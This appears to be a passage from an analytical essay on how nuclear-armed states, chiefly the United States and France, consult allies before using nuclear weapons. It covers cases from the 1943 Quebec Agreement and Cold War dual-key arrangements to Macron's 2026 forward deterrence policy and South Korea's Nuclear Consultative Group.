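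This is a good argument against making any one committee's approval a condition of firing, but a weaker one against a procedure for hearing allies, because NATO could have written a procedure that lapsed if the committee could not meet. Melvin Laird, the US Secretary of Defense, still applied the argument to procedures. Brosio told him in February 1969 that all the allies, especially the smallest, needed a plausible way, fixed in advance, to be heard in a crisis. Laird answered that detailed procedures would bring constraints and preconditions that could paralyze the decision-maker, and might tempt the Soviet Union to test NATO's resolve.

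In May of that year Laird explained to President Richard Nixon how much freedom the United States would keep under the "flexible arrangements" it preferred. SACEUR could discuss a strike informally with Washington without the other allies knowing he was considering one. Even after a formal request, the United States would not have to consult NATO until it had tentatively decided to say yes. The allies would then be commenting on a position the holder had already formed, which is what the Committee of Three had tried to prevent in 1956.

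The American position had hardly changed by May 1974. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US ambassador to NATO, told an NPG meeting that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view". (Michaels mistakenly describes him as defense secretary, a post he took up in 1975.)

In practice the allies came close to the procedure they had described in 1968. By 1983, according to a British government document, a commander's request for nuclear weapons would go to every member government and to the Council. Their views would go on to the United States and Britain, which would announce their decision. The document still included the condition "if time permitted".

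### Allies who agreed with the Americans

Some allies accepted the holder's reasoning, at least for the worst cases. In the early 1950s, Canadian officials resisted giving the United States blanket permission to use Canadian bases and airspace for a nuclear war that began in Asia. But they were willing to assure the Americans that Canada would not expect to be consulted, or even notified, if the Soviet Union attacked North America or another NATO member.

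West German officials feared what a slow decision would do to their country, and they also accepted that "several fingers on the 'safety catch'" would make deterrence less credible. They still asked for a chance to influence Washington before it acted, and repeated the request to the Nixon administration after reaching an agreement with President Lyndon Johnson. The Danish officials who worried about public pressure in the 1950s also held back because taking part in the decision would make them partly responsible for it.

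The allies used the American argument themselves in 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war that committed each to begin "urgent consultations" with the other if there was a risk of nuclear conflict. Georg Leber, the West German defense minister, reported that many German officials read this as a duty to consult the Soviet Union before using nuclear weapons, which seemed to undermine NATO's strategy. The Americans had shown the British the text but had not consulted all their NATO allies. The Americans replied that the agreement did not ban nuclear use, that their obligations to allies stood, and that the agreement would no longer bind them once a war began.

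### How far the American argument holds

Soviet behavior gave the argument some support. In early 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told some of its station chiefs to watch for nuclear consultations in NATO, which it expected to follow a preliminary decision to attack. Lengthy consultation might therefore have given the Soviet Union time to disperse its forces or strike first. But the same instructions described how the consultations would work, and Michaels judges Soviet knowledge of the procedure mostly accurate. The vagueness that American officials defended does not seem to have hidden much from the Soviet Union, though it left some allied governments and commanders unsure who would authorize what.

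Keeping the decision in Washington also didn't address another European doubt about an American response. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Europeans worried that a president whose own cities were exposed to missiles would hesitate to use nuclear weapons for them. Sole control allowed the president to act quickly, but it didn't ensure that he would act. The United States also accepted some limits, such as its joint-decision agreement with Britain, without concluding that deterrence had collapsed. The case against a veto for all fifteen members is therefore much stronger than the case against giving one ally a say over weapons on its own soil.

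Michaels concludes that NATO's leaders put political unity in peacetime ahead of strict procedures, even though this would probably make authorizing nuclear use in a war chaotic. The United States had justified avoiding a veto by the need for a quick decision, but nobody could be sure that the system would produce one.

### France, from Pluton to 1986

France involved its allies less in its nuclear decisions than the United States did. In 1974 it deployed Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile that it would probably have fired at targets in West Germany before Soviet troops could cross into France. The West German government asked for a consultation arrangement like those it had with the United States and Britain, but for more than a decade France did not agree to one. The guidelines West Germany had helped write in the NPG were little use, because nobody expected France to follow an agreed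 NATO strategy.

In February 1986 President François Mitterrand finally pledged to consult West Germany about using tactical nuclear weapons against targets on its territory. When the Cold War ended, the two governments had not settled how the consultation would work, because French leaders did not want anything to constrain their freedom to decide.

Later French presidents offered to discuss the European side of French deterrence with interested governments. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, Fayet (2026) writes that the attempts at dialogue after the Cold War were often unfruitful.

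### What Macron offered in March 2026

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy he called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he began his account of the policy by saying that France would not share with its partners the final decision to use nuclear weapons, or the planning or execution of their use. France has deliberately never spelled out its vital interests, the things it would use nuclear weapons to protect, and it would not share that definition either. It alone would decide whether to fire a single nuclear warning strike, meant to show an enemy that the nature of the conflict had changed.

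Macron gave a constitutional reason for keeping the decision with the French president, who answers to the French people. He also had a strategic reason for refusing partners a guarantee in the strict sense. He said a rigid guarantee would be "imprudente" because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. If France promised to use nuclear weapons whenever an enemy crossed a certain line, it might have to use them earlier than it wanted, and the enemy would know how far it could safely go. American officials had feared that consultation would make a response less certain, whereas Macron wanted to keep some uncertainty about when France would respond, as long as nobody doubted that it could.

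Partners can take part in French nuclear exercises and contribute conventional forces to French nuclear operations. France may also send parts of its strategic air force to their territory when circumstances call for it. Each partner gets a body for political talks with France. This is supported by joint work on threats and intelligence, dedicated communications, and a shared understanding of how a conflict escalates, particularly before it turns nuclear. In return, France hopes they will help Europe build up early warning, air defense and long-range conventional missiles.

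Macron said that France would take its allies' interests into account before using nuclear weapons, but he did not promise to ask them at that point what those interests were. France's 1986 pledge to West Germany went further in that respect, but it covered tactical weapons, and France has since given up the idea of using nuclear weapons tactically.

Later in the speech, Macron complained that others had made the rules of European security, sometimes without Europeans' knowledge, and that even allies had abandoned arms control treaties without consulting anyone. A German or Polish government could one day make the same complaint about a French nuclear decision.

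### What partners have agreed since

Germany responded first. The *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026), issued on the day of the speech, announced a nuclear steering group to discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defense and French nuclear weapons. In July, the *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026), published by the German federal government, specified that the president and the chancellor chair the group jointly. It said their confidential consultations will concentrate on how conventional weapons and missile defenses fit with nuclear deterrence, so that the two countries can manage escalation "beneath the nuclear threshold". The text contains no French promise to consult Germany before crossing that threshold.

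Rafale fighters from France's strategic air force also flew to the German air base at Nörvenich that month. Two Rafales, two German Eurofighters and a tanker aircraft took part in the exercise there, and according to OSW, a Polish research institute, they practiced only aerial refueling. Germany was due to take part in a French nuclear exercise, using conventional forces, before the end of 2026. The Austrian newspaper Heute reported on 2 December, in *Frankreich weitet den Atomschirm auf Europa aus*, that no details had yet emerged.

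Britain has gone furthest in practice. On 20 and 21 October, British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, with no real nuclear weapons aboard. Defense News' *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) quotes the analyst Etienne Marcuz calling this a "revolution" for a French force that had operated in complete autonomy since the 1960s. The French armed forces ministry said the two countries do not share decisions on using nuclear weapons. However, Britain is an unusual partner because it has its own nuclear deterrent and does not depend on France's.

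Ten countries now take part in the French initiative, according to *Britain escorts French nuclear strike. Nine more European allies could follow* in the Polish outlet Defence24. Norway joined the original eight in May and Finland in September. Belgium held its first steering group meeting with France on 25 September, and the Netherlands held its first on 14 October.

On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, agreed a framework for "structured dialogue" on nuclear deterrence and for finding ways their armed forces could work together. Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026) quotes their statement as respecting the independence of the French deterrent. The Élysée, the French president's office, published a *Joint declaration* (2026) with the Netherlands and, the next day, a statement with Denmark on strengthening cooperation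 on forward deterrence.

### Is this only reassurance?

Critics can object that a holder who keeps the whole decision is merely managing its allies' feelings. The allies attend meetings, watch exercises and sign declarations, and the holder then does what it would have done anyway. Much in the record supports this. Brosio himself wanted a procedure partly to "show" that every ally would be heard. Laird's preferred arrangements would have let the United States come close to a decision before most allies knew there was one to make. Germany's consultations with France focus on what happens before the decision that Germans have most reason to fear.

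A defender of the holder's position can accept much of this and still think the consultation worthwhile, because reassurance can change what allies do. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) treats the French offer partly as an attempt to prevent proliferation, since governments that doubt their protectors may want weapons of their own. It cites recent statements by Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, about acquiring nuclear weapons. If regular talks with France persuade Poland not to build a bomb, they are useful even though Poland has no say over France's weapons.

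Consultation below the nuclear threshold may also matter more than it seems. A president decides whether to use nuclear weapons only after other decisions have gone badly, and allies with better air defenses and long-range missiles could give him alternatives. *France has a new nuclear doctrine of 'forward deterrence' for Europe*, from the French research institute Ifri, adds that exercises give partners political familiarity with nuclear questions and "strategic literacy". Allied governments that know how France thinks about escalation can argue with it earlier and in more detail, as West Germany did with the United States in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

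These replies work better for some allies than for others. Finland mainly wants Russia to believe that an attack might bring a French response, so it loses little if it cannot block that response. West Germany in the Pluton years needed to prevent a particular French strike on its own territory, and reassurance could not have done that.

Reassurance also has to last, but France has kept the freedom to withdraw it. Macron cannot run again in the presidential election of April and May 2027, so his successor will decide what happens to the initiative. Marine Le Pen, the far-right politician who is polling strongly, has said that European countries should buy French military equipment if they want French nuclear protection, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Франция се готви за ядрена война с нови тактики и модерно въоръжение*.

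## The case that influence comes from what a party can withhold

France can keep its nuclear decisions to itself partly because its submarines and bombers can operate without a partner's territory. The United States was less self-sufficient during the Cold War. Its bombers used airfields in Britain and Canada, its first intermediate-range missiles had to be based in Europe to reach the Soviet Union, and allied troops would have done much of the fighting in a European war. An ally could refuse to provide airfields, missile sites or troops. That power to refuse may explain why some allies got more of a say than others, if the United States listened to each in proportion to what it needed from them.

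The historian Matthew Jones (2011) argues in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* that American officials in the early 1950s were impatient with British caution, but that British views could still restrain them because the Americans knew they would need allied support in a general war.

If influence comes from what a party can withhold, we should expect an ally's rights to cover little beyond the weapons that depend on its help, and to shrink when the country that owns the weapons stops needing that help. The longest test is Britain, whose governments sought a say over American nuclear weapons from 1943 onward, while the help they could offer kept changing.

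### The consent clause

In 1943 Britain's main contribution was scientific. Roosevelt and Churchill wrote in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that they could finish the bomb sooner by pooling "all available British and American brains and resources", though the United States was bearing far more of the expense. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against third parties only with each other's consent. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to the postwar industrial uses of atomic energy beyond what the president considered fair. Britain never again obtained a right of consent that covered the whole world and had no escape clause.

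The clause was used only once. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, on 1 July 1945, fifteen days before the first test explosion, Churchill gave Britain's approval for dropping the bomb on Japan. He treated the bomb as a matter for the prime minister alone. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, he declined to consult even the ministers in charge of the armed services, and the Cabinet played no part.

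By then Britain had little left to withhold, because its scientists had already done their work and the bombs, aircraft and crews were American. Michaels writes that American officials informed the British of their decision to use the bomb, so in practice Britain's right to a joint decision had come close to a right to be notified. He considers it debatable whether British objections would have changed the American decision. Britain raised none, so the clause was never really tested.

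The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then left American presidents no lawful way to honor the clause, and Britain gave it up in 1948 as part of a new understanding on atomic cooperation, the modus vivendi. Jones quotes Robert Lovett, later the US secretary of defense, as saying that one of the main reasons for the deal was "to kill the Quebec agreement", which had given Britain a veto. The effort to end the agreement suggests that American officials thought Britain's veto had some value.

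Both governments preferred not to discuss what Britain had lost. When Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, wrote to Attlee about it in February 1951, British and American officials worked out together how to answer him. Jones thinks this is probably why the fifth volume of Churchill's war memoirs leaves out the agreement.

### Two promises about the bomb

As Britain lost its veto, the United States came to need British bases. In the spring of 1948 the two countries' military commanders agreed that Britain would serve as a base for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. After the Korean War began in 1950, the US Air Force started delivering bomb casings to British bases, though it kept the nuclear capsules at home. The British Chiefs of Staff thought their government should have a say in how the Americans used these weapons.

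Attlee came home from Washington that December with Truman's unwritten promise to consult Britain before using the bomb. According to the National Security Archive, Truman and his advisers then tried to withdraw it, but the British refused to accept a change to the record of the meeting. They considered the promise valid for as long as Truman was president.

The British also wanted a firmer commitment about the airfields. In talks in 1951, Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, suspected them of seeking an "implied commitment", and Paul Nitze of the State Department opposed "any commitment limiting our sovereignty". But the Americans had bombers at seven British bases, and the National Security Archive concludes that the Americans could not refuse. The result was the "joint decision" wording of January 1952, with its escape clause about the circumstances at the time.

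In March 1953 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, asked the new Eisenhower administration to reaffirm what Truman had told Attlee. Eisenhower and Dulles refused and would reaffirm only the promise about the bases. Otherwise, they offered to take "every possible step" to consult Britain and other allies in an emergency. They saw no point in "whetting the appetite of other NATO countries" for a veto of their own.

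The Americans kept their promise to Britain about the bases they needed but dropped the one about bombs they could use without British help. This is good evidence that Britain's ability to withhold the bases mattered, because the ally and its arguments were the same in both cases. Publicity may explain part of the difference, since Truman had announced the commitment about the bases in a communiqué and made the other in private.

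Britain had less to bargain with when the United States would launch nuclear weapons from outside Britain. In June 1952 Churchill heard a rumor that the United States would use them against dams on the Yalu River, on Korea's border with China, and had to write to Truman to learn that it was false. In Bermuda in December 1953, Eisenhower told Churchill that if the communists deliberately broke the Korean armistice, the United States expected to strike back at military targets with atomic weapons. The main thing Britain could refuse was its political backing. Jones thinks that backing gave British views some weight, but no government could write such leverage into an agreement, and it is hard to tell afterward whether it changed a decision.

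### The understandings follow the weapons

By 1958 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted more than a communiqué. In *A matter of joint decision*, Jones (2024) attributes the agreement Macmillan obtained to pressure from Parliament and to Britain's need to draw up its own procedures for nuclear retaliation. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Patrick Dean, the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, finished the text in June. It set out how the president and the prime minister would reach a joint decision, provided they could contact each other by telephone.

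If there was long warning of a Soviet attack, the two leaders would have time to decide together, and might choose to strike first. If the warning was short, from radar for example, commanders could send their bombers toward the Soviet Union as far as an agreed line, which the crews would not cross without further orders. The Murphy-Dean agreement also restrained Britain, because British aircraft carrying American warheads came under the same joint decision. This gave the president a say over part of the Royal Air Force (RAF).

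Over the following years prime ministers asked for changes whenever the Americans brought in something new. As far as anyone knows, presidents always agreed to update the text. But they did not always accept everything the British wanted. In 1960 Macmillan offered American Polaris submarines the use of Holy Loch in Scotland and suggested a joint decision on any missile launch within 100 miles of Britain. Eisenhower thought a joint decision impractical. He promised that the submarines would not fire from British territorial waters without British consent, but for launches farther out he only repeated his assurance that he would take every possible step to consult. The Pentagon objected to publishing any of this, so Macmillan had to rely on what he called a "gentleman's agreement".

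In 1965, the United States planned to store nuclear depth charges at an RAF base for Dutch naval aircraft to use against submarines. President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed that releasing the weapons to the Dutch would require a joint decision by the two of them. The Dutch had no part in that decision, although their crews would drop the weapons. State Department officials advised against telling them about the basic British-American understanding and wrote that, in general, "the less said the better". The Dutch could still have refused to fly, but Britain, which had the storage site, got the formal right to share in the decision.

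Every new leader had to renew these promises. Kennedy did so within three weeks of taking office in 1961, using a two-page summary that his successors adapted. In April 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the British cabinet secretary agreed on the latest renewal orally, with letters to follow.

The understandings never covered most of the American arsenal. A president who wanted to fire missiles from the United States, West Germany or a submarine in the open ocean owed Britain at most an effort to consult. He also remained free to order rapid retaliation from British bases after a surprise attack. The British wanted some freedom too, and in 1961 they had Kennedy exclude RAF bombers carrying British bombs from the joint decision.

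### Four other bargains

Italy won firmer wording than Britain. It agreed to host American Jupiter missiles under a dual key, then asked for the right to authorize the use of every American nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials offered a vague formula about following procedures set by SACEUR, but the Italians held out until the Americans gave way.

Jacklyn Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?* (2025) quotes the 1962 agreement, under which the two governments would decide to use the weapons "only in agreement", considering the circumstances at the time and their duties under NATO's collective defense clause. Only the Jupiters had a second key. For the other weapons, Italy had a written right of consent but much weaker means of enforcing it. The National Security Archive notes that NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) could in practice use weapons in an emergency regardless of the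 host's rights.

Canada's asset was its geography, because American bombers needed its airspace and wanted its bases. In 1951, to avoid having to ask permission each time, American officials proposed "informal and exploratory" talks. The two governments would compare their assessments of crises that might lead to nuclear use, so that each would know the other's views in advance. The following year, American officials extended the "joint decision" formula to Canada.

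In January 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians that if they accepted American nuclear weapons, "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". He became prime minister that spring and insisted on joint authorization. His own military objected that these were air-defense weapons, useful only with Soviet bombers overhead, when the two governments would have no time to confer. The 1965 procedures largely met this objection with an exception for emergencies such as a Soviet attack on North America or another NATO ally, and it is hard to think of other circumstances in which anyone would have fired the weapons.

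West Germany is the hardest case to explain by what an ally could withhold. It hosted an enormous nuclear stockpile, provided a large army and would have been the main battlefield. In 1967 it asked for immediate notice whenever SACEUR requested a limited use of nuclear weapons from or on German soil, and for the right to confirm any such use by German forces. In 1968 it got a promise of consultation, which was much less than Italy had on paper. If influence followed the size of an ally's contribution, West Germany should have had the strongest rights.

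One explanation is that West Germany could not credibly threaten to refuse. It expected to be invaded first, so it could hardly ask the Americans to remove their weapons. Timing may also have mattered. Italy negotiated its right of consent together with the agreement to store the weapons, whereas West Germany asked for its consultation agreement years after the weapons had arrived.

The Americans also meant to keep Britain and West Germany from learning of each other's understandings. An ally cannot easily demand what its neighbor obtained if it does not know what that was. In 1969 the Nixon administration was dismayed to learn that Helmut Schmidt, then West Germany's defense minister, had told his British counterpart, Denis Healey, about the German understanding.

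Norway, which failed in 1960 to get a firm right of approval over strikes on its territory, had the least to bargain with. It did not allow nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, so it had none to withhold. But accepting weapons did not guarantee that a country would be consulted. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes a Kennedy-era document on American nuclear deployments in countries whose governments Washington believed it did not need to consult.

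### Why Britain declined a second key

Britain had a physical veto over the Thor missiles until they left the country in 1963. By early 1983 it was preparing to host the American cruise missiles that NATO had approved in 1979. Thatcher's government had considered and rejected a dual key for these missiles when NATO approved them. Parliament was now pressing the government to reconsider, and some 35 Conservatives had signed a motion calling for a dual key.

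According to the minutes in the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), senior ministers who discussed the question on 8 March worried about what the United States could withhold from Britain. If the Americans felt that Britain had lost confidence in them, they might become less willing to cooperate, particularly on Trident, the submarine-launched missile Britain was buying from them. That December, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government's reluctance to seek a dual key had any connection with the Trident sale. A defense minister answered no (Hansard, 1983), which is hard to reconcile with the March minutes.

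The ministers also feared that if Britain asked for a second key, Italy would want one too. West Germany could not, for domestic political reasons, accept even an indirect share in control over missiles that could hit the Soviet Union, and it had agreed to take them only if another European country did so on similar terms. A British request might therefore undo the 1979 decision. The ministers also thought that two-key missiles would deter the Soviet Union less than single-key ones.

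They expected a second key to achieve little. They thought it hardly conceivable that a president would ignore the understanding on joint decision, but if he expected Britain to refuse, he would have "many alternative weapons" under sole American control. The cruise missiles in Britain were also unlikely to be among the first weapons fired.

### Moving the launchers

The design of the missile system gave Britain another way to gain some control. The launchers were vehicles that were supposed to leave their base at Greenham Common in a crisis and disperse, so that a Soviet strike on the base would not destroy them. They needed guards both on the base and on the move. The defense secretary, Michael Heseltine, proposed adding about 200 RAF troops to the 220 that Britain had already agreed to provide. British troops would then have been up to two-thirds of the total force.

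The ministers noted that the missiles could not, in practice, be deployed unless RAF personnel actively cooperated. They also considered sending the prime minister's assent to the base through British channels, so that an order to fire would not be valid until the assent arrived. This would have given Britain something close to a second key without having to ask for one.

Michaels cites a 1985 report to the US Senate that made a similar point about host governments in general. Crews could technically fire cruise missiles from inside their bases, but the preferred plan was to move the missiles to designated firing areas outside. Because the move required the national authorities' cooperation, the host would have "an effective potential veto".

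American officials resisted any rule formalizing this veto. In their system, firing a nuclear weapon needed a decision at the highest political level, but the military commander could decide to move one to keep it safe. The British wanted the prime minister's agreement for both. At a second meeting on 28 March, ministers accepted a compromise in which SACEUR could order the missiles off base in an emergency but would otherwise need British approval.

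The minutes of that meeting, also titled *Nuclear Defence Policy*, record a precaution Heseltine suggested. The RAF officer accompanying the missiles and the Ministry of Defence police at the bases would report any dispersal immediately, so that the government could try to have the order changed. The government would not tell the Americans about these instructions. The final agreement, signed on 17 May, left movement off the bases to "agreed NATO procedures".

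Thatcher did get a stronger public line. On 12 May she told Parliament that, under the understandings, no nuclear weapon would be fired or launched from British territory without the prime minister's agreement (Hansard, 1983). She did not mention circumstances. Her ministers had also wanted President Reagan to say something similar in public, since the promise was his to keep. They did not rule out seeking a dual key later if domestic pressure forced them to.

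In all these bargains, allies got physical control only over particular weapons on their own territory. Everything else they got depended on the Americans keeping their word.

| Ally and date | What it could withhold | What it got | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1943 | Scientists and knowledge | Consent to any use against third parties | Legal in form; given up in 1948 |
| Britain, from 1952 | Air bases, later a submarine base and storage sites | Joint decision on weapons in Britain, circumstances permitting | Promised |
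| Britain, 1958–63 | Sites for Thor missiles | A second key | Physical |
| Britain, 1983 | Guards and help in moving cruise missiles | Joint decision, and some power to obstruct movement | Promised, with a partial physical check |
| Italy, 1960–63 | Sites for Jupiter missiles | A second key | Physical |
| Italy, 1962 | Storage sites for other weapons | Consent of both governments to use | Legal |
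| Canada, 1963–65 | Bases, airspace and air-defense crews | Authorization by both governments, except in emergencies | Legal, with wide exceptions |
| West Germany, 1968 | Territory, troops and delivery forces | Consultation on limited use | Promised |
| Norway, 1960 | No weapons on its soil to refuse | An effort to obtain its approval | Promised |

### When the holder can go elsewhere

An ally's leverage lasts only while the holder lacks an alternative to what the ally can withhold. In January 1952 Churchill welcomed American plans for air bases in North Africa because they would give the Soviet Union other countries to target. The same bases would have given American bombers somewhere else to fly from if Britain refused. Holy Loch lost its value as missile ranges increased. The first Polaris submarines carried missiles of fairly short range, so they benefited from a base close to their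 patrol areas. Trident missiles could fly much farther, and the United States closed the base in 1992 without having to break any promise to Britain.

Host states face this problem today. At Ghedi in northern Italy, Italian crews would deliver the estimated 10 to 15 American bombs, so the Italian government could ground its aircraft. At Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would deliver the 20 to 30 bombs. Even at Ghedi, Majnemer points out, the United States could decline to hand over the bombs and use its own aircraft instead, or fly the bombs out of the country. Italy could try to close its airspace or block American movements on the ground, but it would be obstructing its main protector during a war.

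Turkey may be in a somewhat stronger position. American crews would deliver the bombs stored at Incirlik, but Turkey does not let the United States permanently base the aircraft there. The aircraft would have to fly in during a crisis, or the Americans would have to move the bombs elsewhere first.

NATO allies that host no nuclear bombs have less to withhold. Several, including Poland and Denmark, have agreed to support NATO nuclear missions with conventional aircraft, for example by refueling bombers or attacking air defenses. They could withdraw that help, but American forces could do the same work.

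In June 2025, Britain announced that it would take on a delivery role of its own by buying twelve F-35A fighters to carry American B61-12 bombs. According to Policy Exchange's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*, the bombs will stay under American control and custody until the president releases them. A prime minister could ground the British aircraft but could not stop the United States from sending its own.

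### What refusal costs

Refusing may also hurt the ally more than the holder. A government that denies its bases to the United States during an attack risks losing the help it is counting on. It might still face retaliation, because an enemy could hold it responsible for a strike from its soil whether or not it had agreed.

These drawbacks are greatest for the most exposed countries, such as West Germany in the Cold War or Poland today. All five countries that now host American bombs lie behind NATO's front line. Majnemer expects them to worry more about being drawn into a nuclear war than about being overrun. She cites a survey in which most German and Dutch respondents opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Their governments could more credibly threaten to refuse than West Germany could in 1968. But the possibility of refusal worries Poland and the Baltic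 states, which want Russia to believe that NATO would use the bombs.

Hosts may still hesitate to press for firmer rights. Majnemer suggests that questions about who authorizes nuclear use could provoke the Trump administration into accusing Europeans of ingratitude and withdrawing American forces. Thatcher's ministers had a similar fear about Trident in 1983, when they decided not to ask for a second key.

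## The case that only possession, or the option of it, gives a voice

Host states in the Cold War bargained over weapons that the United States could move, replace or fire from somewhere else. Charles de Gaulle, who became president of France in January 1959, thought no such bargain was worth relying on, and that a country that wanted nuclear weapons to protect it had to own some.

### New York for Paris

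De Gaulle's argument began with a worry that had spread in Europe after Sputnik, that an American president would hesitate to use nuclear weapons to defend Europeans once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. He told President John F. Kennedy in Paris in 1961 that he doubted the United States would trade New York for Paris. At a press conference in January 1963, he said that nobody, least of all in America, could tell whether, when or how far the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

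De Gaulle thought that every state puts its own survival first, so he was not accusing the Americans of bad faith. Consultation does not solve this problem, because an ally can give the American president its views without changing what he stands to lose. A French president defending France would have more reason to fire, so Soviet leaders would be more likely to believe that he might. The French strategist Pierre Gallois added that France did not need to match the Soviet arsenal, only to be able to do more damage than conquering France was worth.

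If de Gaulle was right, his argument also applies to French promises. Germans and Poles can wonder whether a French president would risk Paris for Berlin or Warsaw, which is a problem for the offer France made to its partners in 2026.

In a June 1962 speech, McNamara called small independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". The Soviet Union could have destroyed France in response to any French strike, so a French threat to fire first might have been no more credible than an American one. McNamara also feared that an ally attacking Soviet cities on its own would ruin any attempt to keep a nuclear war limited.

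Britain offers some evidence that possession gives a country a voice. In October 1946, soon after Congress cut off atomic cooperation, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued for a British bomb because he did not want an American secretary of state to talk to any of his successors the way one had just talked to him. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain met that condition.

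But access to designs did not give Britain a say in American decisions. Britain already had atomic bombs in 1956, when the United States used financial pressure to make it withdraw from Suez. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy sent the former secretary of state Dean Acheson to Paris. When de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform, Acheson said he had come to inform. France had tested a bomb by then but did not yet have a working nuclear force. Britain had one, but Macmillan learned of the American blockade only about a day before Kennedy announced it.

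A Gaullist could reply that France wanted its bombs to depend less on Washington's decisions, and never expected them to give it a say in those decisions.

### The Multilateral Force

American officials worried that West Germany would eventually follow France and build its own bomb, so they looked for a way to offer it more than consultation. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested that NATO create a jointly controlled force, starting with five American submarines carrying 80 Polaris missiles. By 1963 the plan, now called the Multilateral Force, was for 25 surface ships with eight missiles each. The participating countries would own the ships and missiles together, and each ship would have a multinational crew so that no government could take the ship and its missiles for itself.

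The United States insisted that nobody could fire the missiles without its consent. In the versions American officials favored, the other main contributors would also have had to agree. West Germany could therefore have blocked a launch but not ordered one by itself. Some American officials hinted that the United States might give up its veto if Western Europe formed a political union, but nobody expected one soon.

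This did not answer de Gaulle's objection, since an American president who feared for New York could still refuse. De Gaulle also turned down an offer of Polaris missiles on terms like those Macmillan had accepted at Nassau in December 1962. Those terms required Britain to assign its missile submarines to NATO but let it use them alone when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. De Gaulle doubted that France could pull its weapons out of a shared force in the middle of a nuclear war.

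The Multilateral Force had few other supporters. The British already had their own weapons and saw little use for the fleet. Harold Wilson's government, elected in October 1964, proposed a different force built mainly around existing British and American weapons. The Soviet Union objected that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to the bomb, and made this a major issue in the talks that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress was unenthusiastic too. If only West Germany had joined the United States, the fleet would have looked like the German nuclear force it was supposed to prevent. In December 1964 President Johnson decided not to press the allies, and the plan faded away.

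Sailors from several allied navies successfully operated an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, as a mixed crew in 1964 and 1965. But the allies never found a way to share the decision to fire that gave West Germany more than a veto and left the United States in control. Plans for jointly built AI models may face the same difficulty.

### How talk of a Korean bomb led to a consultative group

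The doubt that de Gaulle described also exists in South Korea. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests since 2006 and had an estimated 50 warheads by January 2024. It may be able to hit the American mainland, although nobody outside the country has confirmed this. In Pacific Forum's *The US and Its Indo-Pacific Allies* (2025), Alexander Hynd and Max Broad write that South Korean elites are familiar with the question of whether Washington would "trade San Francisco for Seoul", and also fear that the United States could make a deal in which North Korea gives up its long-range missiles but keeps the shorter-range ones aimed at South Korea.

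Many South Koreans have drawn de Gaulle's conclusion. A poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reported by The Japan Times (2022), found that 71 percent favored a South Korean nuclear arsenal and 56 percent favored hosting American nuclear weapons. When asked to choose between the two, 67 percent wanted their own weapons and 9 percent wanted American ones. But one of the main reasons people gave for wanting an arsenal was the threat from countries other than North Korea, so doubts about the American guarantee against North Korea do not explain all the support.

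On 11 January 2023, President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that, if the North Korean threat grew worse, South Korea might "introduce tactical nuclear weapons or build them on our own". According to APLN's *The Washington Declaration Fails to Address Seoul's Nuclear Concerns*, his office then raised public expectations of something like NATO's nuclear sharing before a summit with President Joe Biden in April.

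It is unclear whether Yoon wanted a bomb or only wanted the Americans to worry that he might. Adam Mount and Toby Dalton, two American analysts, divide South Korean supporters of nuclear weapons into "zealots", who believe in the weapons, "populists", who want votes, and "alliance bargainers", who hope to get concessions from the United States. Some evidence suggests that Yoon was bargaining. In an indictment of an alleged unregistered agent for South Korea, US prosecutors quote a conversation recorded the day before Yoon spoke, in which the agent's South Korean government contact says that the country wants "a nuclear consultation group with the US" that would involve South Korea in nuclear decisions. Hynd and Broad think that, if this is accurate, Yoon's statement may have been a successful bargaining move.

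Cho Tae-yong, the director of South Korea's National Security Office, said the Americans had come up with the idea of a separate document. That could also be true, since South Korea may have wanted the group while the United States wanted a document in which Yoon renounced the bomb.

### What South Korea gave and received

Biden and Yoon announced the agreement in Washington on 26 April 2023. In the White House's *Washington Declaration* (2023), South Korea declared "full confidence" in the American guarantee and recognized its "enduring reliance" on American nuclear weapons. Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to its civil nuclear energy agreement with the United States. He also promised to apply the full range of South Korean forces to the allies' combined defense.

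In return, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea about any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. The two governments set up the Nuclear Consultative Group (NCG) to discuss nuclear planning and strengthen extended deterrence. The United States also agreed to hold new exercises and to send strategic forces to the area more visibly, starting with a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles.

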